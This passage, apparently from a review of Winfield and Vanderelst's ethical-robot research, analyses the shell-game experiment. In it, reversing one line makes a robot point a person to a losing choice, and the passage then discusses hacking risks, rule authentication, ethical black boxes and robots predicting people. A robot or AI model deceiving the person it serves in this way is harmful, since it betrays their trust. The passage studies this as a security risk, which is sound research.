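- **Competitive robot:** the value is the assistant's own score.
- **Aggressive robot:** the value is the proxy's score with a minus sign in front.

The layer imposes the action with the highest value if the best and worst actions differ by more than 0.2.

The paper doesn't give the buttons' positions. The table below assumes that they are 2 metres apart, that the assistant starts midway between them, and that it reaches either button before the proxy does.

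| Assistant's action | Proxy's score if heading for correct button | Proxy's score if heading for wrong button | Assistant's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.9994 |
| Walk to correct button | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.0000 |
| Walk to wrong button | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Point to correct button | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.9994 |
| Point to wrong button | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.9994 |

If the proxy is heading for the wrong button, the ethical robot scores highest by pointing to the correct one. Walking to the wrong button to block the proxy scores slightly less. If the proxy is already heading for the correct button, four of the five actions score 1.00, including walking onto the wrong button, because the ethical version ignores the assistant's own loss. The real robot did nothing, which is sensible, but the other three actions score the same, and Vanderelst and Winfield give no rule for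 breaking ties.

For the competitive robot, walking to the correct button always has the highest value, but its lead over standing still is only 0.0006. The formula measures distance from the wrong button and does not account for reaching the correct one, so an assistant that stays a metre away from the wrong button already gets almost the full score. If Vanderelst and Winfield had required a lead of 0.2 over the next-best action, as in their published formula for the earlier experiments, the competitive robot would never have moved.

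When the proxy is heading for the correct button, the aggressive robot's best option is to point to the wrong one, which has a value of −0.08. Every other option has a value of −1.00. When the proxy is already heading for the wrong button, doing nothing, pointing to that button and walking to the correct one all have a value of −0.08. Vanderelst and Winfield say that the aggressive robot never goes to the correct button because it isn't motivated by its own gain, but the formula gives it no reason to avoid that button when the proxy is heading for the wrong one.

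A programmer could fix the competitive version by scoring how close each robot gets to the correct button. The ethical robot would still need a small penalty for unnecessary actions, because otherwise doing nothing could score the same as pointing to the button the proxy was already approaching.

The physical robots behaved as follows:

| Version | Proxy starts towards | What the assistant did | Result for the proxy |
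|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Correct button | Nothing | Reached the correct button |
| Ethical | Wrong button | Pointed to the correct button | Switched and reached the correct button |
| Competitive | Correct button | Walked to the correct button | Blocked by the assistant |
| Competitive | Wrong button | Walked to the correct button | Reached the wrong button |
| Aggressive | Correct button | Pointed to the wrong button | Switched and reached the wrong button |
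| Aggressive | Wrong button | Nothing | Reached the wrong button |

Vanderelst and Winfield show the robots' paths in three runs of each combination. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 63%, so they are weak evidence of reliability. The small number of runs matters less here than in the rescue experiments, because a single run can show that the changed line can make the robot harmful. As of late 2026, no other laboratory appears to have repeated the shell game.

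### The argument from misuse

To help the player, Walter has to predict which cup she will choose and how she will respond to his pointing, and know that she dislikes losing money. A robot working for the swindler would need the same knowledge. Vanderelst and Winfield expect that ethical robots will eventually need a basic understanding of people's weaknesses, preferences, desires and emotions. An unscrupulous designer can do more with a robot that understands people better. They concluded in 2016 that work on ethical robots also makes unethical robots easier to build, and that engineers cannot prevent misuse without legislation.

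They nevertheless supported building ethical robots. Winfield wrote that year that the benefits far outweighed the risks, and that for driverless cars there might be no choice. Two years later, in the conference version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) had "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other safety-critical robots. Winfield explained in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) that he was no longer sure the benefits were greater. The experiment was the same in both versions. What had changed was their assessment of the risks, of which they now described three:

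- A manufacturer might secretly program robots to exploit vulnerable customers. They compare this to Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions.
- If a robot has adjustable ethical settings, a user or technician might choose harmful ones, by mistake or on purpose.
- A hacker might change the rules in a whole fleet of driverless cars and turn them into weapons.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider hacking the most serious risk. Hackers can attack ordinary driverless cars too, but Vanderelst and Winfield argue that such cars are much harder to turn into weapons. A few rules control an explicitly ethical robot's behaviour, so an attacker only has to change those. Winfield later called the code for these rules a "single point of vulnerability" in his contribution to Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*.

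The change can be accidental. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, wrote of the earlier NAO experiments with Asimov's laws that even a typing error could completely reverse the robot's priorities, as long as the program still ran. The reversed inequalities in the 2019 verification paper are an error of this kind, though apparently only in the manuscript.

### What one line of code proves

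Vanderelst and Winfield call their result "hardly surprising". If any program scores predicted outcomes and picks the highest, reversing the sign of the scores will make it pick the worst, whether or not the scores have anything to do with ethics. The robot in the corridor protected only itself, but if Blum had added its danger penalty instead of subtracting it, the robot would have headed towards the others. Its infrared sensors would still have kept it from hitting them. A driverless car that predicts where pedestrians will go to avoid them could have the same weakness, even without an ethical layer.

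The shell game therefore doesn't show that ethical robots are easier to corrupt than other robots. To test that, Vanderelst and Winfield would have needed to compare their robot with an ordinary one and measure how much work an attacker has to do to make each one harmful.

Changing a single line was enough partly because the Bristol design keeps the ethical rules in a separate layer, which makes them easy to inspect but also easy to find and replace. Spreading the rules throughout the program would have given an attacker more to change, but also an inspector more to check. Someone who can replace one line of a robot's program can often replace a thousand, so security depends more on who can get access to the program than on how many lines an attacker must change.

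An attacker could also make the robot harmful without changing its ethical rule. The robot knows which button is correct only because the experimenters tell it. If somebody gave it the wrong answer, it would steer the player towards a loss every time. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) make the general point that even the best moral reasoner can reach false conclusions from false premises.

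The aggressive robot also succeeded only because the proxy always followed its pointing. A real player who had lost money twice on a robot's advice would probably ignore it the third time. She would be at much greater risk from a robot that had given her good advice for months before someone changed its code. Vanderelst and Winfield worry that increasingly ethical robots might give people a false sense of security. That false sense of security seems a stronger reason for concern than the length of the code change, but researchers can't study it with a proxy that always follows the robot's advice.

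### Whether to build ethical robots at all

Cave and colleagues responded to the shell game. They point out that many machines without ethical reasoning are also vulnerable to errors and corruption, so avoiding ethical reasoning won't solve the problem. Adding it might even make some machines more resilient. But they accept that the ethical reasoning itself could be especially vulnerable, and say that if it is, that would be a strong reason not to build such machines. They also warn that a corrupted machine that can explain its decisions might persuade people that its harmful actions are justified, a danger that Vanderelst and Winfield did not test.

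Two other replies are less direct. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) challenged the usual reasons for giving machines moral reasoning, including the claim that it would prevent immoral use. The philosopher Erica Neely responded that almost any object can be misused. Someone could drop a heavy object out of a window onto a person's head, but we don't try to make all objects light. Adam Poulsen, who works on care robots, argued that possible misuse is not a good reason to stop research, especially while these machines exist only in laboratories.

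Neely's comparison is a good answer to the demand that a robot be impossible to misuse. It is a weaker answer to the fear of hacking, because a hacker might take control of many robots at once, which nobody can do with ordinary heavy objects. Poulsen's argument supports further experiments but doesn't settle whether anyone should sell the resulting robots. Winfield makes much the same distinction. He regards the research as a way to find out whether a machine can model moral behaviour, but remains sceptical about using such machines in the real world. If they ever became practical, he would want tougher testing and more regulatory oversight for them than for other robots.

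The case against building ethical robots also depends on what a robot would do without ethical rules. If ordinary braking and steering prevent nearly all the harm that a car could cause, an ethical layer gives attackers another target for little benefit. But a care robot has to do something when a patient refuses her medicine, and a fixed response such as always insisting could be harmful even if nobody tampers with it. The shell game is good evidence against trusting an ethical robot without checking its code, but much weaker evidence against building one, because it doesn't measure the benefits that people would give up.

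### Locking the rules

Vanderelst and Winfield propose giving the robot no adjustable settings, so that neither users nor support engineers can change its ethics. Other researchers want more flexibility. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a robot whose "character" can be tuned to the place where it works. Poulsen wants care robots to adapt to each patient's values, but within fixed safety limits so that no one can turn off the most important protections.

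To stop hackers, Vanderelst and Winfield suggest encrypting the rules or having the robot authenticate them with a secure server. In Winfield's 2016 version of the paper, the server issues a cryptographic "ethics ticket", which the robot needs before it can use its ethical functions. A failed check would stop the whole robot in the 2016 version, but in the 2018 version it would switch off only the ethical rules, and the robot would carry on without them.

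If a failed check stops the robot, an attacker who blocks the connection to the server could immobilise a whole fleet. If a failed check switches off only the ethical layer, the same attacker could stop a rescue robot from rescuing anyone. The second option would be fairly safe in the shell game, because an assistant without an ethical layer has no goal and stands still.

Authentication confirms only that the rules are the approved ones. It would not catch a false report about which button is correct, or help if the manufacturer had approved harmful rules. Vanderelst and Winfield admit that determined hackers might steal the keys. They see no technical protection against a dishonest manufacturer, and rely instead on its fear of being found out and on standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots.

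### Recorders, standards and law

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed fitting every robot with a recorder, like the one that logged the NAO's decisions in 2019, that would continuously store sensor readings and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators would need this record to discover how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it. According to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, the recorder is called "ethical" because its designers think it would be irresponsible to deploy social robots without one.

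Winfield and his colleagues later built and tested recorders for the e-puck and another robot, MIRO, as he reported in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). The draft standard, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), covers the secure recording of sensor data, motor actions and control decisions. The project team also presented the draft to robotics experts and policy makers at a meeting with a British parliamentary group.

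The record of decisions matters because a robot's movements can be ambiguous. Suppose an investigator knows only that the proxy walked to the wrong button while the assistant stood still. The assistant might have failed to predict the loss, or it might have predicted the loss and preferred it. A log of the values it gave to its five actions would show which. But the log can't prevent the first loss, and it has to be secure enough that whoever changes the rules can't also change it.

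The engineering association IEEE has a broader standard for transparency, IEEE 7001, which defines levels of transparency that an assessor can measure and test. IEEE (2022) lists it as active, approved in December 2021 and published the following March. It applies to both physical robots, such as care robots and self-driving vehicles, and software such as chatbots, according to the OECD's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives the example of driverless cars whose simple recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

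A manufacturer doesn't have to follow an IEEE standard unless a law or contract requires it. Vanderelst and Winfield wrote in 2018 that proposals for governing robots had not yet led to binding, enforceable codes of conduct, although existing laws on weapons and product liability applied to some robots. They wanted a legal framework for all robots, including those without ethical rules. Winfield wrote in 2025 that no ethical robots were in real-world use, so nobody has yet had to apply such laws to a product whose ethical rules someone had changed.

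## Two robots that each predict the other

In the experiments so far, only one robot looked ahead, so a simple forecast of the others' movements was usually right. If a second robot also predicts and plans, each robot's forecast depends on a decision the other hasn't made yet.

### The pedestrian experiment

Winfield and his colleagues had two robots approach each other head-on. Both ran the same consequence engine. Mathias Schmerling of Humboldt University had adapted it from Blum's corridor program, and Chen Yang, one of Winfield's master's students, later updated it. Each engine simulated its own robot in full but used a ballistic model for the other robot, which predicted that it would go straight on.

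In June 2018, Winfield reported five runs. In four of them the robots passed each other easily, usually because one predicted a collision and turned first. In the fifth, both turned towards the same side at the same moment and did a brief "dance" before getting past each other. In *The pedestrian experiment* (Robohub, September 2018), Winfield wrote that these dances happened in between one in ten and one in five trials. The two reports are compatible, because one dance in five runs could come from a true rate between about 1% and 72%.

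The September results all came from simulated robots, each running its own simulation inside the larger one. Yang had got the experiment working on physical e-pucks only that week. *Experiments in artificial culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2022) attributes the one-in-five figure to real robots, but neither 2018 account confirms this.

### One dance, turn by turn

Suppose that Blue is driving east and Green is driving west along the middle of a corridor, and that each engine makes a new decision every half second. The engines' rules then lead to a sequence like this:

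1. Each engine extends the other robot's path in a straight line and predicts a collision if its own robot carries on. Swerving north and swerving south look equally good. Small differences in the robots' starting directions happen to tip both of them south.
2. Half a second later, each engine receives the other robot's new heading, which is south. It assumes that the other will keep going that way, so north looks clear. Both robots turn north.
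3. Each engine now finds the other robot heading north, so south looks clear. Both turn south again.

The dance goes on until something makes the robots behave differently. If Blue turns north slightly early, Green's next measurement already includes that turn. Green then stays on the south side, and they pass. In one of the simulated dances, the robots passed each other only after each had turned five times. Winfield was still trying to find out what ended the dance. Small differences in timing or position are a plausible cause, since they also seem to have let the e-puck complete some of its rescues when two proxies were in danger.

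At every turn of the dance, both robots have a false belief, in the limited sense that each acts on a wrong prediction about the other. Winfield suggests that the experiment arguably demonstrates false beliefs, which developmental psychologists regard as a key part of theory of mind. But psychologists usually test whether a child can recognise a false belief in somebody else. The child watches a girl put a toy in a box and leave the room, then watches another person move the toy. To pass, the child has to predict that the girl will look in the box.

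Blue couldn't pass a test like that. Its model of Green contains Green's position, speed and direction, but not Green's predictions. Blue has a false belief in the same sense as a robot with an out-of-date map. Winfield calls the example unsophisticated and accepts that none of his robots would pass the tests that the psychologists Premack and Woodruff gave to chimpanzees in 1978.

### Why a better model of the other robot may not help

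Blue could try to avoid the mistake by simulating Green's engine as well as Green's body. It would then predict that Green is about to swerve. But Green may be simulating Blue's engine too. Blue would then have to work out what Green predicts Blue will do, and so on without end.

| How far Blue reasons | Blue's prediction | Blue's action | Result if Green reasons equally far |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Green goes straight on | Swerves | Both swerve, perhaps to the same side |
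| Two steps | Green swerves, expecting Blue to go straight on | Goes straight on | Both go straight on |
| Three steps | Green goes straight on, expecting Blue to swerve | Swerves | Both swerve, perhaps to the same side |

Blue's prediction is right only if one robot reasons an odd number of steps and the other an even number. Two identical robots always reason the same number of steps, so both predictions are wrong, whatever that number is.

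Deeper reasoning also takes far more computing. In the corridor, the engine had time for about 30 simulations of 10 seconds each before its next decision. If Blue had to work out all of Green's decisions within each simulation, it would need 600 more simulations for each of its own possible actions, because Green makes 20 decisions in 10 seconds and considers 30 actions each time. For all 30 of Blue's actions, the total would be 18,000, or 600 times what the computer could run in the time available. Another level would multiply the work by about 600 again. Blue could save time by working out only Green's first decision, but it would then miss all the later ones.

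### Ways to end the regress

The simplest remedy is to stop at a fixed depth. *Agents That Model Agents* (2026) argues for exactly two levels for software agents that help run mobile phone networks. An agent with one level can read another's reports, but it needs the second to estimate how distorted they are, and it can check that estimate against its own measurements. At a third level it has nothing left to measure, so each guess rests only on other guesses. But *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) cites evidence that deeper reasoning is especially useful in negotiations where the parties lack information about each other. Two robots in a corridor can see most of what matters, so they probably have less to gain from deeper reasoning.

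*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) describes a planner that keeps separate beliefs for itself and for the other agent. The planner searches a tree of possible futures in which the two agents' choices alternate, up to a planning horizon.

*Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations* (Reasoner and Bezzo, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test on physical robots. The robots search for a task that needs the whole team, and they can't send each other messages. Each robot keeps an estimate of where every teammate is, and of where that teammate thinks everyone else is. When a robot finds the task, it works out which teammates have probably already found it and when, then simulates what each of them would have decided to do at that point. If it concludes that one teammate, Green, has already gone to fetch another, Red, it removes "fetch Red"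 from its own options.

Reasoner and Bezzo call their deepest estimates third-order because they describe what one robot believes a second robot believes about a third. These estimates still contain only one belief inside another, so the design goes no deeper than *Agents That Model Agents* recommends.

The robots also try to be predictable. After driving round an obstacle, a robot returns to where it predicts its teammates expect it to be. The pedestrian robots did nothing like this. If a robot made its own movements easier to predict, the others would need less elaborate reasoning to predict them.

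In 600 simulated trials, Reasoner and Bezzo compared their method with a simpler one that estimated only the teammates' positions. Their method was at least as fast in 93.3% of the trials and slower in the other 40 or so. When a robot chose to fetch a teammate, the team saved an average of 169 seconds, though that average appears to include only the trials that improved. Reasoner and Bezzo also tested teams of two and three real robots. In the run they describe in detail, three robots finished in 115 seconds, compared with 199 for the simpler method, a saving of 42%. The 57.8% in the paper is the 115 seconds as a share of the 199.

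A convention can make deep reasoning unnecessary. Ships that meet head-on each turn to starboard, so neither captain has to guess what the other will do. In the pedestrian experiment, a programmer could add a small bonus to every point on a robot's right. If Blue and Green each moved to their own right, they would head for opposite walls. The bonus would need to be bigger than the random differences between the options, but much smaller than the penalty for danger, so that a robot could still go left if its right was blocked.

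Robots could also tell each other what they are about to do. If one announced "I'm going left," the two would stop blocking each other, provided they didn't both speak at once. Winfield and Blackmore suggest a way to avoid this for robots that tell each other stories. Each robot waits for a random time, and whichever finishes waiting first speaks. The same method could decide which of two pedestrians chooses a side. But messages can arrive late or get lost, so Reasoner and Bezzo did without them.

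Randomness could work even without messages. Suppose that whenever both robots find themselves on the same side, each tosses a coin to decide whether to stay or switch. Half the time, exactly one of them switches and they can pass. The chance that they are still blocking each other after five rounds is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. The pedestrian experiment included neither this rule nor the bonus for the right-hand side.

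Robots that meet repeatedly may not need a fixed rule. *Robot simulation experiments* (2021), from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes two simulated robots with an adjustable balance between following their own intentions and following what they observed. When both had the same moderate setting, they spontaneously took turns leading and following. *AToM* (2025) describes a robot that predicts what people will do while also estimating how they predict the robot. It initially failed to predict that a person would give way, but its predictions improved over repeated encounters. At a doorway, a robot using one rival method wrongly predicted what a person would do, went first and collided with them, while a robot using AToM's prediction waited.

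### Inferring a goal from a detour

A robot can also use its own planner to work out what another robot was trying to do. *Rational imitation for robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) bases its method on experiments with infants. In 1988, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff found that 14-month-olds who had watched an adult switch on a light with her head would do the same. In later studies, infants were more likely to use their hands if the adult's hands had been occupied, as though they understood that she'd had no choice.

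Vanderelst and Winfield used two NAO robots, a demonstrator and an imitator. The demonstrator walked to a small table while overhead cameras sent its position to the imitator. The imitator then planned a route from the demonstrator's starting point to the table, allowing for any obstacles in the demonstrator's way. If the two routes were about equally long, it concluded that reaching the table was the only goal. If not, it added the midpoint of the demonstrator's path as an extra goal and planned again. It kept adding points this way until the difference in length fell below a threshold.

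Suppose the demonstrator walks 3 metres to a table that is 2 metres away by the direct route. Reaching the table doesn't explain the extra metre. If the planned route through the midpoint is 2.9 metres long, it is only 0.1 metres shorter than the actual walk, so the imitator treats the midpoint as somewhere the demonstrator meant to go.

The imitator then walked to the table from a different starting place. Winfield's 2018 review shows three runs of each of three conditions.

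| What the demonstrator did | What the imitator inferred | What the imitator did |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to the table | The table was the only goal | Walked straight to the table |
| Made a detour although the direct route was clear | The detour was also a goal | Went to the table by way of the detour |
| Made a detour because obstacles blocked the direct route | The table was the only goal | Walked straight to the table |

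Winfield concludes that the imitator inferred the other robot's intentions, but a fourth condition in the original paper limits this claim. Vanderelst and Winfield put the obstacles in the way but programmed the demonstrator to make the detour regardless, along the path it had taken when the direct route was clear. The imitator again ignored the detour, which they say confirms that it doesn't take the demonstrator's internal intention into account. It only checks whether an efficient robot would have needed to travel that far. This is often a good guide to intention, but it misses a deliberate detour when obstacles would have required one anyway.

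Because the imitator compared only the lengths of routes, it also couldn't tell a deliberate walk round the left of an obstacle from an equally long one round the right. It needed to observe the whole walk first, so a rescuer couldn't use this version of the method to stop somebody halfway to a hole.

The method can also teach a robot something useful. In a second experiment, Vanderelst and Winfield removed part of the floor from the imitator's planner, so it took an unnecessary detour. After the imitator watched the demonstrator walk straight across the missing part, it used points from that walk to fill the gap and adopted the shorter route. This happened in all three trials.

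### Robots that tell each other stories

Imitation can pass on only what a robot has done, but Winfield has proposed that robots could also pass on what they have only simulated. Suppose robot A tests a left turn in its consequence engine and predicts a collision. It then says aloud, "If I turned left, I would collide with the wall." Robot B recognises the words, converts them back into an action and runs that action through its own engine, in place of one it would have generated itself. A's statement is a story, which is fictional if A never makes the turn and historical if A has already made it.

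Winfield uses the pure design here, because B handles A's action exactly as it would its own. The two robots need the same kind of engine, and a programmer has to give each word the same meaning in both. B also needs to know where A was, because a left turn from B's own position might not lead to a wall.

A harder problem arises when A has found a hazard, such as a hole, that B doesn't know about. Winfield and Blackmore suggest that a robot could run all the stories it has heard through its engine and retell the most dangerous ones to warn others. But if B's simulated world contains no hole, B will simulate A's route and find it safe. The warning would help only if B also added the hole to its simulated world, and B would then have to decide whether to trust A.

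*Experiments in Artificial Culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2021), a preprint of the 2022 paper, describes robots that the Bristol group had built and others that it had only planned. The group had built "Copybots", e-pucks without a consequence engine that watched each other through their cameras and copied each other's movements. Copying errors accumulated. One robot misread a triangular path as a figure of eight, and later copies preserved the mistake. The group had also built the robots with consequence engines and run the pedestrian experiment.

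The storytelling robots, or "Storybots", were still a proposal. In the preprint they "are equipped" with language, but the 2022 version changes this to "are being equipped" and describes the experiments as in preparation. Neither version reports one robot telling another a story. Winfield and Blackmore expected mishearings to change the stories as they spread, much as the Copybots' errors had changed the movements they copied.

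### "Why did you do that?"

The same mechanism might let a robot explain its actions to a person. Winfield imagines an elderly woman with a care robot. The robot has a model of her, but she has either no model of the robot or a wrong one, so she may stop trusting it when it does something she doesn't understand. He proposes that she be able to ask, or press a button to ask, "why did you just do that?" The robot would re-run its latest actions in the simulator and put the result into words, such as "I turned left because I didn't want to bump into you."

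To do this, the robot needs a memory, because the basic engine clears its results after each decision. Winfield and Blackmore point out that if a robot stored the simulated sequence that led it to choose an action, it would in effect remember its reason. A stored result is more reliable than a new simulation, which might start from slightly different positions and come out differently. Even an accurate explanation can contain a false belief. For example, after the dance, Blue could truthfully report that it turned north because it predicted that Green would keep going south.

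The woman might also ask in advance, "What would you do if I fell down?" The robot would set up its simulation with her lying on the floor, test its possible actions and describe the one it would choose. It would need a much better model of her than the ballistic one, which cannot represent a fall or an injury. It would also have to fill in details she left out, such as which room she was in and whether she could speak.

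The robot's answer would be more reliable for its first action than for what followed. To predict a series of its own decisions, it would have to run its engine repeatedly inside the simulation, which is the same regress, this time with itself. If somebody had asked the dithering e-puck what it would do with two proxies in danger, its engine would have picked one to rescue without predicting that the robot would soon turn back. Winfield offers both kinds of explanation as a thought experiment and has no evidence about whether they would help anybody understand a robot.

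### Two rescuers and one victim

None of the experiments described here put two ethical robots together, so what follows is only an inference from the robots' rules.

Suppose two rescuers, A and B, are equally far from a person walking towards a hole, and both follow Winfield's rescue rule with a ballistic model of each other. At first, each predicts that the other will carry on with its own task, so both go to help. Half a second later, each sees the other heading into the person's path and predicts that this will make her turn away. Each now predicts that she will be equally safe whatever it does itself, so under the rule both go back to their own tasks. At the next decision she is in danger again, and both turn round. Like the pedestrians, they may keep reversing together, and she may reach the hole.

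Small differences between the robots might break the pattern in time, as they seem to have in other experiments. Simulating each other's engines wouldn't reliably help, because if each robot concluded that the other was bound to attempt the rescue, neither would go.

If both robots committed to the rescue instead, they would probably save her, though both would have to interrupt their tasks. They might get in each other's way, because each would also swerve to avoid the other. But an extra rescuer is usually a much smaller problem than none. In Reasoner and Bezzo's search team, by contrast, a robot that wrongly assumes a teammate has taken a job normally only delays the team. A rescuer should therefore be slower to assume that another robot is dealing with the emergency. It could keep going until the person is safe, or until the other robot has confirmed that it is close enough to reach her,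 and return to help if that rescue fails.

A convention such as "the nearest robot goes" would prevent most duplication, but measurement errors could make each robot conclude that the other was nearer. A fixed order, such as serial number, would settle those cases. Both robots would have to know the order, which is easy to arrange within one laboratory. Robots from different manufacturers might not be able to run copies of each other's programs, so a shared public rule would probably be more useful than a deeper model of each other.

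## A care robot that guesses what a person is about to do

A care robot can't run a copy of a person's program, as it could with an identical robot, so it has to guess what the person will do from what it can see. In *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots*, Zapata, Pérez and colleagues (2024) had their robot simulate the person as though she were another robot like itself, which they call "like-me" simulation. They also replaced the proxy human with real people in two of their three tests, though only 11 took part.

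The robot, Shadow, comes from a laboratory at the University of Extremadura in Spain. It is a wheeled platform with a 360-degree camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. In the basic scenario, a person crosses a room towards a couch, and a ball lies on the floor in her way. Shadow can only drive to an object it can see, because it has no arm to remove the ball and no loudspeaker to warn her.

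### Two programs and a shared memory

Zapata and colleagues define an intention as a link between a person and an object, such as the couch. Shadow keeps these links in a working memory, a network in which each person and object is a point and the connections record positions and relationships. Several programs read and write to this memory. Some update it from the camera and lidar, and a physics simulator normally keeps a matching copy of the scene.

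Two further programs make the predictions. The first lists the objects in the person's field of view and treats each one as a place she might be going. It can't tell how far up or down she is looking, so it tries several angles. For each combination of object and angle, it runs a simulation in two steps:

1. It plans a route to the object on a map that includes only what she could see at that angle. If the ball is out of view, the route may go straight through it.
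2. It moves the simulated person along this route in the full scene, including the ball, using a copy of Shadow's own path-following program.

If she hits something, the program marks the intention as dangerous in the working memory. That activates the second program, which looks for a way Shadow could prevent the collision. It sends the simulated robot to each visible object in turn and simulates the person's walk again with the robot standing there. Shadow is much bigger than the ball, so the simulated person may now see it and plan a route around it. If this prevents the collision, the program writes the move to the working memory and the real robot carries it out. The program rejects any move that would take too long.

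During these simulations, the system disconnects the simulator from live perception so that it can move the simulated person and robot without changing Shadow's record of where they really are. Afterwards, the simulator goes back to copying the real scene. Each prediction starts from a snapshot, which is a disadvantage because the person can keep moving while Shadow runs the simulations. Shadow took about 0.75 seconds on average to find a suitable move, and a person walking at 0.5 metres per second covers 37 centimetres in that time.

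Shadow's own map includes the ball, but the map it gives the simulated person may leave it out. This lets Shadow represent, in a simple way, someone else's false belief that the floor is clear, which the robots in the pedestrian experiment could not do. The design falls between Winfield's hybrid and pure versions because the simulated person plans routes as Shadow does but doesn't predict what Shadow will do.

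Unlike the Bristol engines, which score their options, the second program only checks whether a move prevents the collision. The published procedure gives no way to choose between two moves that work. Zapata and colleagues suggest stopping at the first one, mainly to save time. If a person might be heading for any of three objects and the program tries four angles, it needs 12 simulations. If two of those end in a collision and Shadow could drive to three objects, it may need six more. Every additional person or type of action adds to the total.

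### Tests in simulation and with people

For the first test, Zapata and colleagues ran the scenario 180 times in a second simulator, which took the place of the real room. They varied the starting positions, but the person always walked straight to the couch at 0.5 metres per second. They discarded 13 runs in which Shadow detected no intention. Their percentages for the other 167 correspond to these counts:

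| | Shadow predicted a collision | Shadow predicted no collision |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 54 | 0 |
| No danger | 34 | 79 |

Shadow identified all 54 dangers, but this result leaves out the 13 runs in which it detected no intention and so couldn't predict where the person's intention would lead. If the person was in danger in all 13, Shadow missed 13 of 67 dangers, or 19%.

It also raised a false alarm in 34 of the 113 safe runs, or 30%. Zapata and colleagues report 20%, which is the share of all 167 runs. They attribute the false alarms to inaccurate shapes for the person and obstacles in Shadow's simulator and to errors in the lidar's distance measurements.

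Shadow found a move that would prevent the collision in 46 of the 54 dangerous runs (85%). In the other eight, it predicted the collision but found no way to prevent it. Shadow took an average of 0.75 seconds (standard deviation 0.31) to find a move after detecting a collision, not including the time it then needed to drive there.

In the second test, six people unfamiliar with the experiment used a joystick to steer a simulated walker towards the couch. They saw the room through a virtual camera angled so that the ball was out of view. All six avoided the ball after Shadow appeared in front of them.

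The third test used the real robot. Five people crossed a room towards a chair while reading a sheet of paper, with a backpack in their way. In all five trials, Shadow drove up to the backpack before they reached it. The participants were surprised to varying degrees, but all carried on towards the chair.

As in the NAO experiments, five successes in five trials are weak evidence of reliability. Zapata and colleagues also report no trials without the robot, so the results don't show how many people would have tripped. In the real room, the experimenters had told the participants to ignore the backpack, so although they didn't expect the robot, they presumably knew that there was something on the floor.

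The only danger in any of the tests was bumping into or tripping over a single object. An earlier humanoid, described in *On Blocking Collisions between People, Objects and other Robots* (2018), estimated the risk that a moving object or robot would hit someone, then tried to block the collision.

Shadow also has to recognise the hazard. Zapata and colleagues replaced the ball with a backpack in the real room because the recognition software identified backpacks more confidently. A wet patch or the edge of a rug might never get into the simulation. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) discusses a robot whose predictions were wrong because it hadn't detected a bump. It proposes that the robot replay the event in its simulator with different possible causes and keep the best explanation. The robot could do this only after running into the bump, which it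 could then add to its model.

### Where a person differs from the robot

Treating a person as a robot works well enough for a short walk across a flat floor to something in plain view. People and robots both have to go round solid objects, and neither can avoid what they don't detect. Shadow's forecast doesn't depend on why the person wants to sit down. If she has to walk round a table, the forecast should be better than a ballistic one because Shadow plans her route.

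But Shadow can only predict that she will do something it can do itself, which means going to a visible object. It can't predict that she will bend down to pick up the ball or leave to answer a phone in another room. She can also step over a ball that Shadow would have to drive round.

Many of Shadow's unnecessary rescues are of people who have already seen the danger. Shadow can't tell how far down someone is looking, so it marks the walk as dangerous if any of the angles it tries would hide the ball and lead to a collision, even though the person may be looking straight at the ball.

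In *Collision Risk Assessment via Awareness Estimation Toward Robotic Attendant* (2020), Koide and Miura tried to infer from the way a person walks whether they have noticed an obstacle. The work was meant for people with early dementia, who may walk normally but overlook obstacles. Koide and Miura assumed that people usually start to go round a box once they have noticed it, and otherwise walk as if it weren't there. This let them create training examples for a neural network without endangering anybody, by adding virtual obstacles to the recorded paths of ordinary pedestrians.

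They then tested the network on 15 walks by four students, whose glasses blocked their view of a cardboard box on the floor. The students bumped into it on 10 of the walks, and the network predicted all 10 collisions from 10 metres away. It also wrongly predicted a collision in two of the other five walks, and in one of those it was still wrong at 1 metre. No robot intervened in these trials.

In the journal version of the Shadow experiment, *Guessing Human Intentions to Avoid Dangerous Situations in Caregiving Robots* (2024), Zapata and colleagues object that such a network can't show why it raised a false alarm. Shadow's working memory shows which destination and route led to the prediction, so an engineer can look for the error. But the network could still help Shadow decide whether a predicted collision needs a response.

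Other researchers estimate people's awareness to keep robots out of their way. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026) proposes using a warehouse robot's own camera to estimate whether workers have noticed it. In *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (2026), Tadano, Tamura and colleagues presented a robot that distinguishes distracted pedestrians from attentive ones and adjusts its route. They tested it with 12 participants in 252 trials. In both cases the robot is the hazard, but a care robot could similarly estimate whether a person has noticed a ball.

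Shadow can also intervene unnecessarily when a person changes her mind. It considers several destinations but doesn't estimate how likely each one is, and Zapata and colleagues assumed for their tests that people always take the dangerous route. If the way to the couch is dangerous and the way to the door is safe, Shadow will intervene even if the person is probably going to the door. Zapata and colleagues say that a robot among real people would have to keep checking whether the danger remains, and stop if its help is no longer needed.

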